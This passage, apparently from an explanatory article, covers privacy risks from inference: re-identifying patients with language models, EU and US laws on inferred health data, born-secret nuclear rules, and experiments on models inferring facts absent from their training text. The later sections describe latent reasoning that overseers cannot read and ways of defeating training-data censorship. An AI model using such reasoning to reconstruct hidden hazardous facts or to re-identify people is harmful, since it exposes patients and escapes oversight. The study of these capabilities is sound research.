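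These figures probably exaggerate how easily real secrets leak. The question writers made sure the paragraphs contained the answers, and GPT-4o may have remembered some of them because it had trained on Wikipedia. Another experiment in the paper gives better evidence of how often a secret leaves usable traces. Rollings and Oard hid 150 randomly chosen links in a network of general facts. Three programs then tried to pick out each hidden link from 100 false ones, using facts that were already public and others awaiting release.

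| What happened | Hidden links |
|---|---|
| All three programs could infer the link from public facts alone | 21 |
| No program could infer the link, even with every fact available | 46 |
| No single deletion could prevent the inference | 35 |
| A single deletion gave some protection against at least one program | 48 |

Nearly a third of the secrets were safe without any deletion, and more than a third could not be protected by any single deletion. Most of the false links were implausible, which made the programs' task easier, so more secrets would probably have been safe under a stricter test.

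### The argument from traces

The general argument is that a fact's causes and effects leave traces in other facts. A diagnosis, for example, is reflected in the patient's drugs and tests. A step in a technical procedure has to start from what the previous step produces and supply what the next one needs, so the surrounding steps limit what a missing step could be.

To hide a fact completely, someone would have to remove every clue that changes the odds that it is true. But people often want the document because of those clues. A patient's record with no trace of diabetes is useless for studying diabetes. A textbook that left out every principle behind a dangerous procedure could not teach the harmless uses of those principles.

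Sweeney makes the same point about databases, where hiding everything that permits an inference can leave the data "practically useless". Deciding what to hide is also hard. Sweeney cites a proof by Su and Ozsoyoglu that blocking all exact inferences in a certain kind of database is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. That proof concerns inferences from known rules inside the database. Outside knowledge makes the task harder, because whoever releases the data cannot foresee what every reader will know.

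Medical statistics can be partly protected from inference, because researchers often want to know about groups rather than individuals. Differential privacy adds random error to statistics so that they come out nearly the same whether or not any one person's data is included. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* covers attacks that use published statistics to estimate a sensitive fact about everyone in a dataset, and presents differential privacy as a provable defence. It works for totals and averages, but publishing averages does not help a hospital that wants to share the doctors' notes themselves.

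Hiding patients in a group or adding random error can protect medical records, but neither method works for hazardous technical knowledge. The secret in that case is a general fact, so there is no individual to hide, and enough random error to obscure it would also distort the legitimate science around it.

### What language models change

Holders of this view think language models make inference cheaper and let people do it on a larger scale and from ordinary prose. The money and work that re-identification required used to protect people. Barth-Jones cites an estimate that re-identifying one person through voter lists cost anywhere from nothing to $17,000, depending on the state. Without the news reports, an attacker would have had to check the birth dates of all the men aged about 50 in an area of 35,000 people to be sure of a match like Weld's. A model with web access can do much of that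 searching and comparing, and can repeat it for thousands of targets.

Language models' ability to read prose may be the bigger change. Matching a voter list to hospital data works because both have a column for birth dates. Doctors' notes have no such columns, so someone has to read them first, and a language model can do this for an attacker as well as for a hospital. Lermen and colleagues re-identified forum users from ordinary posts, which is good evidence that models can find usable clues in prose. Models also have much of the expert knowledge that concerned Lipton and Wong, so an attacker no longer needs medical training to see what a combination of drugs suggests.

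Rollings and Oard's results partly support this. GPT-4o inferred more secrets than the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, which inferred more than a smaller Llama. Today's models are much stronger than any of these. The language models were worse at preventing inferences. When Rollings and Oard asked GPT-4o to name one sentence to delete, it chose well in 54% of the cases where a good choice existed, which was no better than chance. The specialised program chose well in 94%. A hospital or government that relied on a general model to find dangerous sentences might therefore have missed many that the same model could exploit.

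A model makes searching easier, but it does not fill gaps in the sources. If another man has the same birthday but appears on no list, neither a model nor a person can rule him out. A model that tries to identify thousands of people will also produce more false matches, which somebody has to check.

### How strong the traces are

The main objection to the argument from traces is that it leaves out how strong the traces are. A fact can leave traces everywhere and still be hard to infer. In the earlier calculation, three independent clues raised the probability of a rare condition from 0.01% to only about 1%, so someone who concluded that the patient had it would be wrong about 99 times out of 100. Many drugs treat several diseases, and several steps might fit the same gap in a procedure, so someone trying to fill the gap might have to test each one.

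One reply is that people who release data should have to prove it is safe. In *No silver bullet*, Narayanan and Felten (2014) wrote that "there is no evidence that de-identification works either in theory or in practice". In a summary on Princeton University's CITP blog, they called attempts to measure how well it works unscientific. ITIF (2014), a Washington think tank, answered that everyone knows de-identification sometimes fails, but that it is "blatantly false" to say it never works.

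Narayanan and Felten's claim is too strong. If attackers can match only 2 of 15,000 properly de-identified records, that is good evidence that the protection worked against that attack, but weak evidence that it would work against an attacker with other sources or better software.

Researchers therefore have to measure the strength of the traces separately for each kind of data, as Treutlein and colleagues have done for facts scattered through a model's training text and Jiang and colleagues for patient records. A high score in such a test means little on its own, because someone can often guess a common condition correctly without ever seeing the patient's record. The useful figure is how much more often a model is right with the remaining facts than without them.

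## The view that rules should cover the inference itself

People who hold this view care less about whether someone can infer a fact than about who infers it and what they do with it. *The New York Times Magazine* reported in 2012 that the retailer Target calculated a "pregnancy prediction" score for shoppers from their purchases of about 25 products, so it could time its coupons. Target had obtained the purchase records in the ordinary course of business, and none of them mentioned a pregnancy, so there was no sensitive fact to remove. If Target wronged its customers, the wrong was in calculating the score or using it.

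### Contextual integrity

Much of the theory comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) that information should flow by the norms of the setting it came from. The theory describes each flow by whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it passes, such as in confidence or for money. A change in any of these can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. The *Privacy* section of *Bit by Bit*, a textbook on social research, gives the example that few patients mind a doctor sharing their records with another doctor, but many would mind the doctor selling the same records to a marketing company. Nissenbaum defines privacy as "a right to appropriate flow of personal information" and rejects definitions based on secrecy or control.

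Inference complicates this because it turns one kind of information into another. A store can infer from a shopper's lotion purchases that she is pregnant, which people normally tell doctors and family first. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) examines whether the norms for the original data are enough to govern what someone infers from it. Contextual integrity can handle the shopper's case by treating the pregnancy as a new kind of information with its own norms. It has more trouble with data such as bare GPS coordinates, which "appear to have no meaning" and so are not covered by its norms, even though a series of them can show that someone visits a cancer clinic every week.

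People also disagree about what the norms are. Patients, hospitals and software companies have different ideas about whether medical notes may be used to train a commercial model, and no long-standing custom settles the question. Nissenbaum would ask whether the new practice serves the purposes of medicine better than the old one did, but the same people will often disagree about the answer. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* describes her theory as perhaps the dominant account of privacy among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science, but American state privacy laws still mostly rely on companies giving notice and customers agreeing.

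Some philosophers doubt that an inference can violate privacy at all. *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* discusses a principle that a person who gives up privacy over some facts also gives it up over whatever follows from them. This is plausible for private thoughts, since a dinner guest does nothing wrong by noticing that a friend has stopped drinking wine and guessing why. It is much less plausible for a company that scores millions of customers and acts on the scores, because people cannot agree to conclusions they cannot foresee.

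### A right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2018), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute proposed making the idea a legal right. Their examples include inferring susceptibility to depression from how people use Facebook and Twitter. They argued that European law gave people much more control over the data they hand over than over what companies conclude from it. In 2014, for instance, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that applicants for Dutch residence permits could see the personal data in officials' notes about them but had no right to see the legal analysis.

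Under the proposal, a company would have to justify a high-risk inference before drawing it. An inference is high-risk if it invades privacy, damages a reputation, or is hard to verify but used in important decisions. The company would have to explain why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision, and whether the data and method are accurate. The person concerned could then challenge the inference.

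An insurer that wanted to infer depression from social media posts would first have to defend using posts that people wrote for their friends, and then explain why depression should affect the price of the policy. Even if it did both, it might fail the accuracy requirement. Suppose 5% of customers have depression, and the method detects 80% of them but also flags 10% of everyone else. Among 10,000 customers, it would flag 400 correctly and 950 wrongly, so about 70% of the flagged customers would not have depression.

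The proposal suits an insurer that runs one scoring system for one purpose, but it fits a general chatbot badly because its operator does not know in advance what users will ask the chatbot to infer. EU law still contains no general right of this kind, although the Court of Justice has since given inferred facts more protection in a different way.

### Inferred health facts in EU law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, which include health, religion and sexual orientation. Article 9 bans organisations from processing such data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, medical care or research. The text left some doubt about whether the ban covers sensitive facts that are inferred rather than stated.

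The Court addressed this in case C-184/20, *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2022). Lithuania required people who received public funds to declare their interests, and it published the declarations online. As Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* explains, the declarations included information about a "spouse, cohabitee or partner". Readers can often deduce someone's sexual orientation from their partner's name. The Court therefore held that publishing such names counts as processing specially protected data.

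Health is on the same list as sexual orientation, and the Court applied the same approach to medicines in the 2024 *Lindenapotheke* case. It ruled that an online order for pharmacy-only medicines is health data, even if the medicine needs no prescription and the buyer may have ordered it for someone else. In a 2023 case about Meta, it had said that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. As of late 2026, an inferred health fact about an identifiable person therefore counts as specially protected data under the GDPR.

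This reading is hard to limit. Illnesses leave traces in shopping, travel and work, so if data become sensitive whenever a reader could deduce an illness from them, much ordinary data is health data. The Court has not said how probable the deduction must be. Requiring a high probability would leave out weak clues that together reveal an illness, while accepting a low one would put a supermarket's sales records under the same rules as a hospital's files.

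### The Commission's proposed changes

A European Commission draft leaked in November 2025 would have reversed the Court's approach. The draft of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, protected only data that "directly reveals" a sensitive fact. According to PYMNTS, it excluded facts reached by "comparison, cross-referencing, collation or deduction". Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* notes that a pattern of visits to a health clinic, for example, would have lost its special protection.

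The Commission dropped this change before publishing the proposal on 19 November. Newman (2025) reported in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* that Anu Talus, who chairs the European Data Protection Board, was "quite relieved".

Two of the changes that remained also affect inference. One would have narrowed the definition of personal data. According to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*, the test would be whether the particular organisation holding the data could identify someone by means it was likely to use. A company holding de-identified records could then have argued that the GDPR did not apply to it. That argument would have depended on how well language models can re-identify people and whether the company was likely to use one to do so.

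The other change would let organisations process sensitive data while developing or operating AI. According to a note from the presidency of the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, the exception would apply only where an organisation does not aim to process such data but some remains anyway. It could cover a developer whose training text contains stray remarks about people's illnesses, but presumably not a company that sets out to infer diagnoses.

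The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that they kept the existing definition of personal data and added standards for pseudonymization. They also supported allowing some use of sensitive data to train AI, with safeguards. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that companies could train AI on personal data in general without consent if they have a "legitimate interest", though people could object.

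In noyb's *AI* (2026), the campaign group's chairman, Max Schrems, calls this last provision a "digital expropriation of Europeans". The group also argues that the right to object adds nothing as a safeguard because people already have it. That criticism is fair, but a legitimate interest would not by itself lift the separate ban on processing health data.

None of this is law yet, so the Court's broad reading still stands. The European Parliament must agree its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027, and then negotiate with the member states. Tar's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes a draft from the Parliament's civil liberties committee that would delete several of the proposed relaxations. Members have since submitted more than 1,000 amendments, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026).

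### Whom HIPAA binds

The US has no general equivalent of the GDPR. HIPAA protects medical information only when it is held by health insurers, clearinghouses that convert billing data between formats, doctors, hospitals and other providers that bill electronically, or contractors that handle patient information for any of these, which the law calls business associates. If a hospital's software infers that a patient has diabetes, HIPAA protects the inference as it would a doctor's written diagnosis.

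A company that offers a chatbot to the public is usually in neither group. HIPAA gives patients a right to copies of their records and does not restrict what they do with them. When a patient uploads a copy to a consumer chatbot, the company is serving the patient rather than the hospital, so HIPAA does not cover the copy or anything the chatbot infers from it. If the hospital had paid the company to analyse the same record, the company would have needed a business associate contract, and HIPAA would have applied. In Harvard Law Today's *Does HIPAA protect what you tell ChatGPT?* (2026), law professor Glenn Cohen warns that patients who share medical records with AI face new risks.

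A patient could delete the Safe Harbor identifiers before uploading the record, but that would do little to hide their identity if the chatbot account includes their name, e-mail address and payment details.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, fills part of the gap by acting against companies that mislead their customers. In 2023 GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs, agreed to pay $1.5 million after the FTC accused it of sharing users' health information with Facebook, Google and others despite promising not to. Such enforcement gives chatbot users some protection, but much of that protection depends on what the company promised.

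### State laws that name inferred data

Washington State went further with its My Health My Data Act of 2023. The act protects "consumer health data", which it expressly defines to include health information that a company infers from non-health information, including with algorithms or machine learning. A company needs consent to collect or share such data unless it must do so to provide something the customer asked for. It needs a signed authorization to sell the data, and customers can sue over violations.

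Guidance from Washington's attorney general uses a pregnancy score like Target's as an example. The act protects the score even though the purchases behind it were not health data. Purchases of toiletries stay outside the act until a company uses them to infer something about a customer's health. The Court of Justice, by contrast, considers what the original data could reveal. Washington's rule is easier to follow, because a shop doesn't have to treat every purchase record as health data. It is also harder to enforce, since customers may never learn that a company made the inference.

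Nevada passed a similar law but did not let customers sue under it. California's general privacy law counts inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of someone. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that businesses must disclose these inferences to customers who ask. This requirement addresses part of Wachter and Mittelstadt's complaint, but a customer has to know which business to ask.

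| Who infers a diagnosis | HIPAA | Washington's act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital, about its patient | Applies | Exempt, because HIPAA applies | Applies, with an exception for care |
| A consumer chatbot company, from an uploaded record | Usually does not apply | Applies | Applies |
| A shop, from purchases | Does not apply | Applies | Applies |
| A neighbour, out of curiosity | Does not apply | Does not apply | Usually does not apply |

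The table's entries are for people who live where each law applies. The largest gap is in the last row. Washington's act regulates organisations, and the GDPR exempts purely personal activity, so neither stops a neighbour from using a language model to work out who is ill.

American laws of this kind also face a constitutional obstacle. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted selling records of what each doctor prescribed or using them for marketing. The Court treated creating and sharing information as speech. Supporters of privacy rules can answer that Vermont lost largely because it singled out marketers while letting others use the same records, and that the Court mentioned HIPAA as a more consistent approach. A ban on inferring certain facts would still be closer to a ban on speech than a rule about how hospitals store files would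 be.

### Born secret

One US law already covers inference of technical knowledge. The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, defines "restricted data" as all data about designing, making or using atomic weapons and about certain nuclear materials, except what the government has declassified. The law restricts this information from the moment someone thinks of it, even if no official has marked it as secret, so it is called "born secret". The definition makes no exception for a private citizen who works the information out from public sources.

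The government tested this rule in 1979, when it filed *United States v. Progressive* to stop a small political magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with little scientific training, had written the article from published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants, without access to classified documents. The government argued that even if the individual pieces were public, the article combined concepts that nobody had published together before.

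Judge Robert Warren sided with the government in March and barred publication. He accepted that the article did not give instructions that anyone could follow at home, but thought it might help a medium-sized country develop a weapon faster. He also thought that wrongly allowing publication could lead to nuclear war, a worse outcome than wrongly restricting the press.

The order lasted about six months. Meanwhile, other people were working out similar conclusions, including Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected documents about nuclear weapons. On 16 September a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Hansen on the subject, and the next day the government said it would drop the case. *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. No higher court ruled on whether the government may forbid people to publish what they infer from public sources.

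The case shows that a court can delay publication of an inference, but it is poor evidence that a court can keep one secret. The lawsuit drew attention to an article that might otherwise have had few readers, and by suing, the government suggested that Morland was broadly right. Anyone who enforces a rule against a particular inference risks confirming it in the same way.

### Classification by compilation

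US secrecy rules are much narrower outside nuclear weapons. Under President Obama's 2009 order, officials may classify a compilation only if it reveals a relationship that meets the ordinary standard for secrecy. A list of supply deliveries might qualify, for example, if the individual deliveries are public but the full list shows where a secret base is.

The order applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls. An agency can therefore use it to classify its own list, but not one that a private researcher compiled from newspapers. The agency also cannot stop a language model from drawing the same conclusion if the individual deliveries remain public. Classification by compilation works best when the government also controls the pieces and can withhold them under the mosaic theory.

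Biology and chemistry have no born-secret rule. A 1985 presidential directive leaves the results of federally funded basic research unrestricted unless the government classifies them. Someone who infers a dangerous relationship by combining two published papers has usually broken no secrecy law, though other laws punish anyone who uses such knowledge to make a weapon.

### Inferences that leave no record

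The most obvious objection to this view is that nobody can police a thought. A nurse who reads two charts and realises that one patient infected another leaves no record of the inference. A company that runs a language model on its own servers can keep a record by storing the questions and answers. But anyone can download an open-weight model, which its developer has published for others to run, and use it on a private computer where no company sees the questions.

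Supporters of this view reply that the law can regulate what people do with an inference even if it cannot detect the inference itself. Two American laws apply regardless of how an employer or insurer came to its belief about a person. The Americans with Disabilities Act bars many employers from dismissing someone because of a disability, and it also covers people whom the employer wrongly believes to be disabled. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars employers and health insurers from discriminating on genetic information, which includes the illnesses of relatives, so it protects a person whose risk someone inferred from a parent's diagnosis.

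These laws help only if a victim can show why the employer acted. An applicant who never hears back will rarely learn that a model inferred an illness from a gap in employment. The laws are also little use against the misuse of dangerous technical knowledge, because punishment comes after the harm.

The other reply is to control and record access to the facts people draw inferences from. HIPAA already requires hospitals to log activity in systems that hold electronic patient information. In 2011 the health system of the University of California, Los Angeles, paid $865,500 to settle allegations that staff had repeatedly looked at patients' records, including celebrities', without a legitimate reason. Hospitals can use these logs to find out who opened a record, though not what that person concluded from it. Britain's secure research systems also limit the outside data that many inferences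 depend on.

A company that runs a language model can do more than a hospital, because its logs may contain the inference itself. If one account submits a thousand de-identified records and asks who each patient is, the company can notice and close the account. This works against careless or large-scale misuse, but less well against someone who spreads the questions across several accounts, and not at all against someone running a downloaded model.

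Logging also creates a privacy risk. A chatbot company's logs contain the records that patients uploaded and the diagnoses that the model inferred from them, so thieves and lawyers have reason to seek them. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case brought by newspapers. A company can reduce the risk by keeping logs for only a short time and limiting who may read them, but then investigators have less information.

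### Diagnosis and research

Rules on inference could also stop work that people want. Doctors diagnose illnesses by inferring unrecorded facts from symptoms and tests, and a model that refused to infer illnesses could not help them do this. Contextual integrity avoids this problem in principle, because it permits a doctor to infer what an employer may not, but a language model often cannot tell which of them is asking. If developers prevented certain kinds of inference, as Weidinger and colleagues suggest, they would therefore restrict both doctors and employers unless they checked who their users were. Some AI laboratories do check this before giving fuller help with biology.

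Research raises a similar problem. In Britain, the Cancer Loyalty Card Study compared the shopping records of 153 women with ovarian cancer and 120 without it. The women with cancer bought more pain and indigestion remedies, starting about eight months before diagnosis. The researchers drew the same kind of inference as Target, from the same kind of data, but the women had agreed to it and stood to benefit from earlier diagnosis. A ban on inferring health from shopping would have stopped the study, but a rule based on purpose and consent would allow it.

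Even that rule makes research harder, because researchers who must ask each person for consent get fewer participants, and those who agree may differ from those who refuse. Both the GDPR and Washington's act have exceptions for research, but researchers often do not know in advance what a dataset will let them infer, so it is hard to describe their purpose when they ask for consent or apply for approval.

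A born-secret rule would be much more disruptive in biology than in nuclear weapons research. Scientists who connect findings about how a virus spreads may be trying to design a vaccine, and they would have to describe a new idea to an official before they could learn whether it was legal to discuss. When Congress wrote the rule for nuclear weapons, most of the research took place in government laboratories, where nearly everyone who needed to discuss the secrets already had permission.

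## Whether models work out relationships absent from their training text

What language models can infer determines how well removing a fact from their training text protects it, and how much rules on inference would have to cover. Out-of-context reasoning is especially hard to guard against because the model combines facts from its training without writing out steps that a person could read. In 2024, models could do this in simple cases but often failed. By late 2026 they were much better at it, although the clearest evidence comes from trivia questions.

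### A city known only by its distances

A developer might censor a model's training text by deleting every document that states a dangerous fact but keep others that hint at it, such as descriptions of standard laboratory protocols. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model could still piece the fact together from hints spread over many documents, and then state it.

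"Connecting the Dots" tested this with harmless facts. In its best-known experiment, the hidden facts were the identities of five cities. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model whose training had already covered world geography, by continuing its training on a small set of new documents. They labelled Paris "City 50337" and gave similar labels to São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Most documents stated one distance or compass direction between a labelled city and a known one, for example that City 50337 is 11,800 kilometres from Santiago. No document stated which city a label stood for.

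One distance reveals little, because the places 11,800 kilometres from Santiago form a huge circle. The distance from Sydney gives another circle, which crosses the first at two points, and a third distance usually identifies the right one. Anyone with a globe and a few of the documents could find Paris this way, but the model was trained on each document separately. Treutlein and colleagues also made the task harder by using only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no nearby city would reveal the answer, and by randomly changing each distance by up to 200 kilometres. Each label had 5,045 documents.

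The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 about the labelled cities without showing it any distances. It named the right city 56% of the time, averaged over ten fine-tuned copies. They also asked it to pick a common local food from a list of five, with the wrong answers taken from nearby countries. It gave the right food a 57% probability, compared with 20% for a random guess. To do this, it had to connect the label to a country and the country to its food.

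Using famous cities made the task easier. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even when the documents included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell Paris from London, but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. If other hidden facts work the same way, a model will tend to replace a rare diagnosis with a common one, so its inferences would be least reliable for some of the facts that patients most want to hide.

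### Coins, functions and parities

The city task was one of five, and each tested a different kind of inference.

| Task | What a training document showed | What the model had to infer | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | A distance or direction | Which city a label stands for | Named the city 56% of the time |
| Coins | The result of one coin flip | Whether and how far a coin is biased | Often knew the direction of the bias, but could not tell biased coins from fair ones |
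| Functions | One input and its output | The rule, such as "add 14" | Stated most of the simple rules but struggled with complex ones |
| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs, with no name for the rule | Which two of five rules produced the data | Poor, but above the baseline |
| Parity | Whether a sum of hidden 0s and 1s is odd or even | Each hidden value | Gave the right value 80% probability, against 50% for guessing |

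A model can give a right answer by luck or habit, so Treutlein and colleagues compared each score with a baseline. To check whether GPT-3.5 often answered "add 14" whatever its training documents contained, for example, they counted how often it gave that answer for functions with other names. A model that picked one of the 19 rules at random would be right about one time in 19. For multiple-choice questions about cities, the baseline was the score of GPT-3.5 without the extra training. The fine-tuned models beat the baselines on all five tasks, though not on every question.

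The coin task shows that a model can absorb information it cannot state reliably. It takes at least 122 flips to tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time and be right nine times in ten. Every fine-tuned model preferred the answer 80%, so the half trained on a 70% coin were wrong when asked directly. But the models trained on an 80% coin preferred that answer more strongly, and by comparing the strength of the preference, the researchers could correctly sort 22 of the 24 copies of GPT-3.5 by the coin they were trained on.

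Some failures had no obvious cause. GPT-3.5 correctly stated the rule "subtract 1" about 65% of the time but never identified "add 5", often answering that the function added 1, 2 or 3. It also beat the baseline by only 6% when it had to apply one inferred function to the result of another. This is a serious limit, because someone reconstructing a technical procedure may have to infer several missing facts and combine them correctly.

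GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave it, which excluded the function task because of its cost. On coins, mixtures and parities, GPT-4 was no better at predicting new data of the kind it had trained on, but it was better at answering questions about the hidden facts, so it had improved at inference in particular. This compares only two models, and OpenAI had not published how they differed, so it is weak evidence that larger models infer more.

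The researchers also tried putting up to 200 of the documents in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of training it on them. The model then did no better than the baseline on cities, coins and parities, and did worse than the fine-tuned models on functions and mixtures. This is surprising, since a person would find the task far easier with the documents in view. The comparison was uneven, because the fine-tuned models saw thousands of documents and the researchers did not let the prompted model write out any working. But going from 10 documents to 200 barely helped, so the number of documents is probably not the whole explanation. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the fine-tuned models had probably inferred the hidden facts during training, rather than recalling the documents when questioned. If so, a developer who reads a model's conversations would see the conclusion but not how the model reached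 it.

### A new label for an old concept

In a post about their paper on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Treutlein and colleagues wrote that the tasks were so simple, and the results so brittle, that safety-relevant cases were unlikely at the time. They expected the ability to improve with model size but were unsure whether it would ever become dangerous. Their tasks were also easier than real life because the training documents contained little except clues. In ordinary training text, the clues to a secret are scattered among millions of irrelevant documents, although the greater variety of that text might help a model connect them. They also reported that nearly every task they tried had worked, so the five in the paper were not rare successes picked from many failures.

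A commenter on the post found the results unsurprising, arguing that training only tied a new label to a concept the model already had. On this account, GPT-3.5 already had a concept of Paris, connected to everything it knew about France, but "City 50337" was not connected to any city before the extra training. Each document slightly strengthened the connection between the label and whichever concept best predicted the distances, until the model reliably associated the label with Paris. The model could then answer questions about food in City 50337 because it could already answer them about Paris. The commenter doubted that this counts as reasoning.

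One author accepted that this could explain the results, but pointed out that the models were much more reliable at predicting new training examples than at answering questions about the hidden facts. If training only had to connect a label to the right concept, a model that learned to predict the distances should also be able to name the city. A later check in the same discussion found only a weak correlation, about 0.16, between how well models predicted a function's outputs for unfamiliar inputs and how often they stated its rule correctly.

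Even if the commenter is right, the experiment matters for medical privacy, because re-identifying a patient also means linking a label to something already known. An attacker only needs the model to connect "Patient 50337" to a person described in its training data. Most patients are far more obscure than Paris, however, and the mistake about Ankara suggests that obscurity gives some protection.

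The objection is stronger for hazardous technical knowledge. If a missing step is a familiar technique that the remaining documents don't mention, a model may only have to connect the gap to a concept it already has. These experiments don't show that a model could come up with a step that requires a new idea. Another commenter worried that a model could use each inferred concept to infer the next, until it had learned things far removed from anything in its training text. GPT-3.5's poor scores when combining functions suggest that it could do little of this.

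### Two facts in a row

In two-hop recall, a model must recall one fact to find another. For example, to name the Nobel laureate from the year Taylor Swift was born, it must first recall the year. The model has already learned both facts, so researchers can test this ability without further training. But a right answer does not prove that the model used both facts.

*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, when Los Angeles hosted the games, so the answer is the United States. But Johansson is American, and many documents mention her and the United States together. A model could answer correctly by naming the country most closely associated with her, without recalling the year. When documents mention both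 the subject of a question and its answer, a correct response may therefore come from simple association rather than inference.

To prevent this, Yang and colleagues left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training text. On the remaining questions, the best models succeeded about 80% of the time when the middle fact was a country, but only 5–6% of the time when it was a year. A model that does well on one kind of relationship may therefore do badly on another.

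In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts that could not have appeared in their earlier training text. The models failed to combine two invented facts unless they could write out the intermediate step, but they could combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, a model that learned a fictional Kevin's favourite programming language could use what it already knew about that language to answer a question about Kevin.

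The combination that worked is common in medicine, where a patient's prescription is a new fact and the disease that the drug treats is general knowledge. The combination that failed is closer to an inference about relatives, in which one document names a patient's sister and another mentions the sister's hereditary disease. This failure may not be permanent or even typical, though, because models learn invented facts in brief extra training and seem to combine them less well than facts from their original training.

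### From behaviour to explanation

A doctor making a diagnosis usually reasons from effects to a likely cause, which philosophers call abduction. The conclusion is uncertain because several causes may produce the same effects. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested whether models could reason this way using explanations learned in training.

Researchers used three fictional chatbots. Two came from earlier research: Pangolin, which always answers in German, and Albatross, which answers only "yes" or "no" and is always wrong. They created the third, Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, on 300 questions and answers describing each chatbot, without any examples of what the chatbots wrote. They then gave each model a conversation in which its own replies resembled those of one of the three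 chatbots, and asked the model for its name.

GPT-4o gave its name as Pangolin at least 84% of the time after one or more German answers, compared with 49% of the time with no preceding conversation. The German text therefore influenced it, although Pangolin was already its most common answer. GPT-4o did not reliably identify the other two chatbots, and seeing words that began with vowels made it less likely to answer Axolotl. GPT-4o mini showed no sign of abduction for any of the three chatbots.

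In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues trained models in seven rounds to use more and more words that begin with vowels. GPT-4o models that had earlier learned the description of Axolotl used such words about half the time after four rounds, while other GPT-4o models took seven. Again, learning the description made no difference for GPT-4o mini. Imran and colleagues suggest that only sufficiently capable models can reason in this way. The evidence is thin, since it comes from two models and a few invented chatbots, but it is consistent with GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5.

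### French speakers and Java programmers

A model that can infer unstated facts may also infer false ones. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that correct inferences and false associations come from the same mechanism. The researchers fine-tuned five small open models on facts about fictional people. In one version, everyone who lived in Paris spoke French. The training text gave both city and language for a fifth of the people and only the city for the rest. When the researchers asked what language the rest spoke, the models inferred French.

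In other versions, the paired facts were unrelated. For example, if all the Parisians in the training text programmed in Java, the models inferred that another Parisian did too. Four people per group were enough for the models to learn such a link.

Huang and colleagues measured how highly each model ranked the expected answer among ten candidates, with 0 as the top rank. For the real link between city and language, all five models had average ranks between 0 and 0.13. Across the four kinds of arbitrary link, the averages ranged from 0.15 to 4.55. A model that ranked the five answers of the right type first, such as the five programming languages, but put them in random order would average 2. The models did better than that in 17 of 20 cases, so they usually learned the arbitrary links, though less well than the real one. The real link was probably easier because the models had already learned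 that people in Paris tend to speak French.

The paper also offers a mathematical explanation based on a very simple model. The model includes a matrix, or grid of numbers, that turns a person's details into an answer. If the model stores the matrix as the product of two smaller parts, as language models normally do, it learns to infer the missing facts. If it stores the matrix as a single block, it learns the facts it has seen but infers nothing about anyone else. Both versions can represent the same matrices, so the difference comes from which matrix training finds.

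With two parts, training favours a matrix with a small nuclear norm, a measure of size that tends to be low when a few patterns account for most of the content. A single pattern that connects Paris to Java for everyone gives a smaller norm than a separate entry for each person. The model therefore applies the pattern to people whose programming language it has never seen. The training process cannot distinguish a causal link between living in Paris and using Java from a correlation.

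The word "hallucination" is a little harsh here, because every example in the training text did support the link with Java. The mistake was to generalize from a handful of examples when common sense gives no reason for a connection. Similar mistakes with medical data could harm patients. If a model's training text includes diagnoses for only a few of a clinic's patients, and they all have the same illness, the model might infer that the clinic's other patients have it too. That inference could look just like a correct one, and a misdiagnosed patient would have to show that it was wrong.

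### Answering without written reasoning in 2026

Newer models are much better at combining facts without writing out their reasoning. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, published on 1 January 2026, reports results on questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The models had to answer immediately. Greenblatt chose types of question with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common one would score below 5%, and tried to avoid questions whose subject and answer were obviously associated.

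| Model | Two facts in a row | Three facts in a row |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
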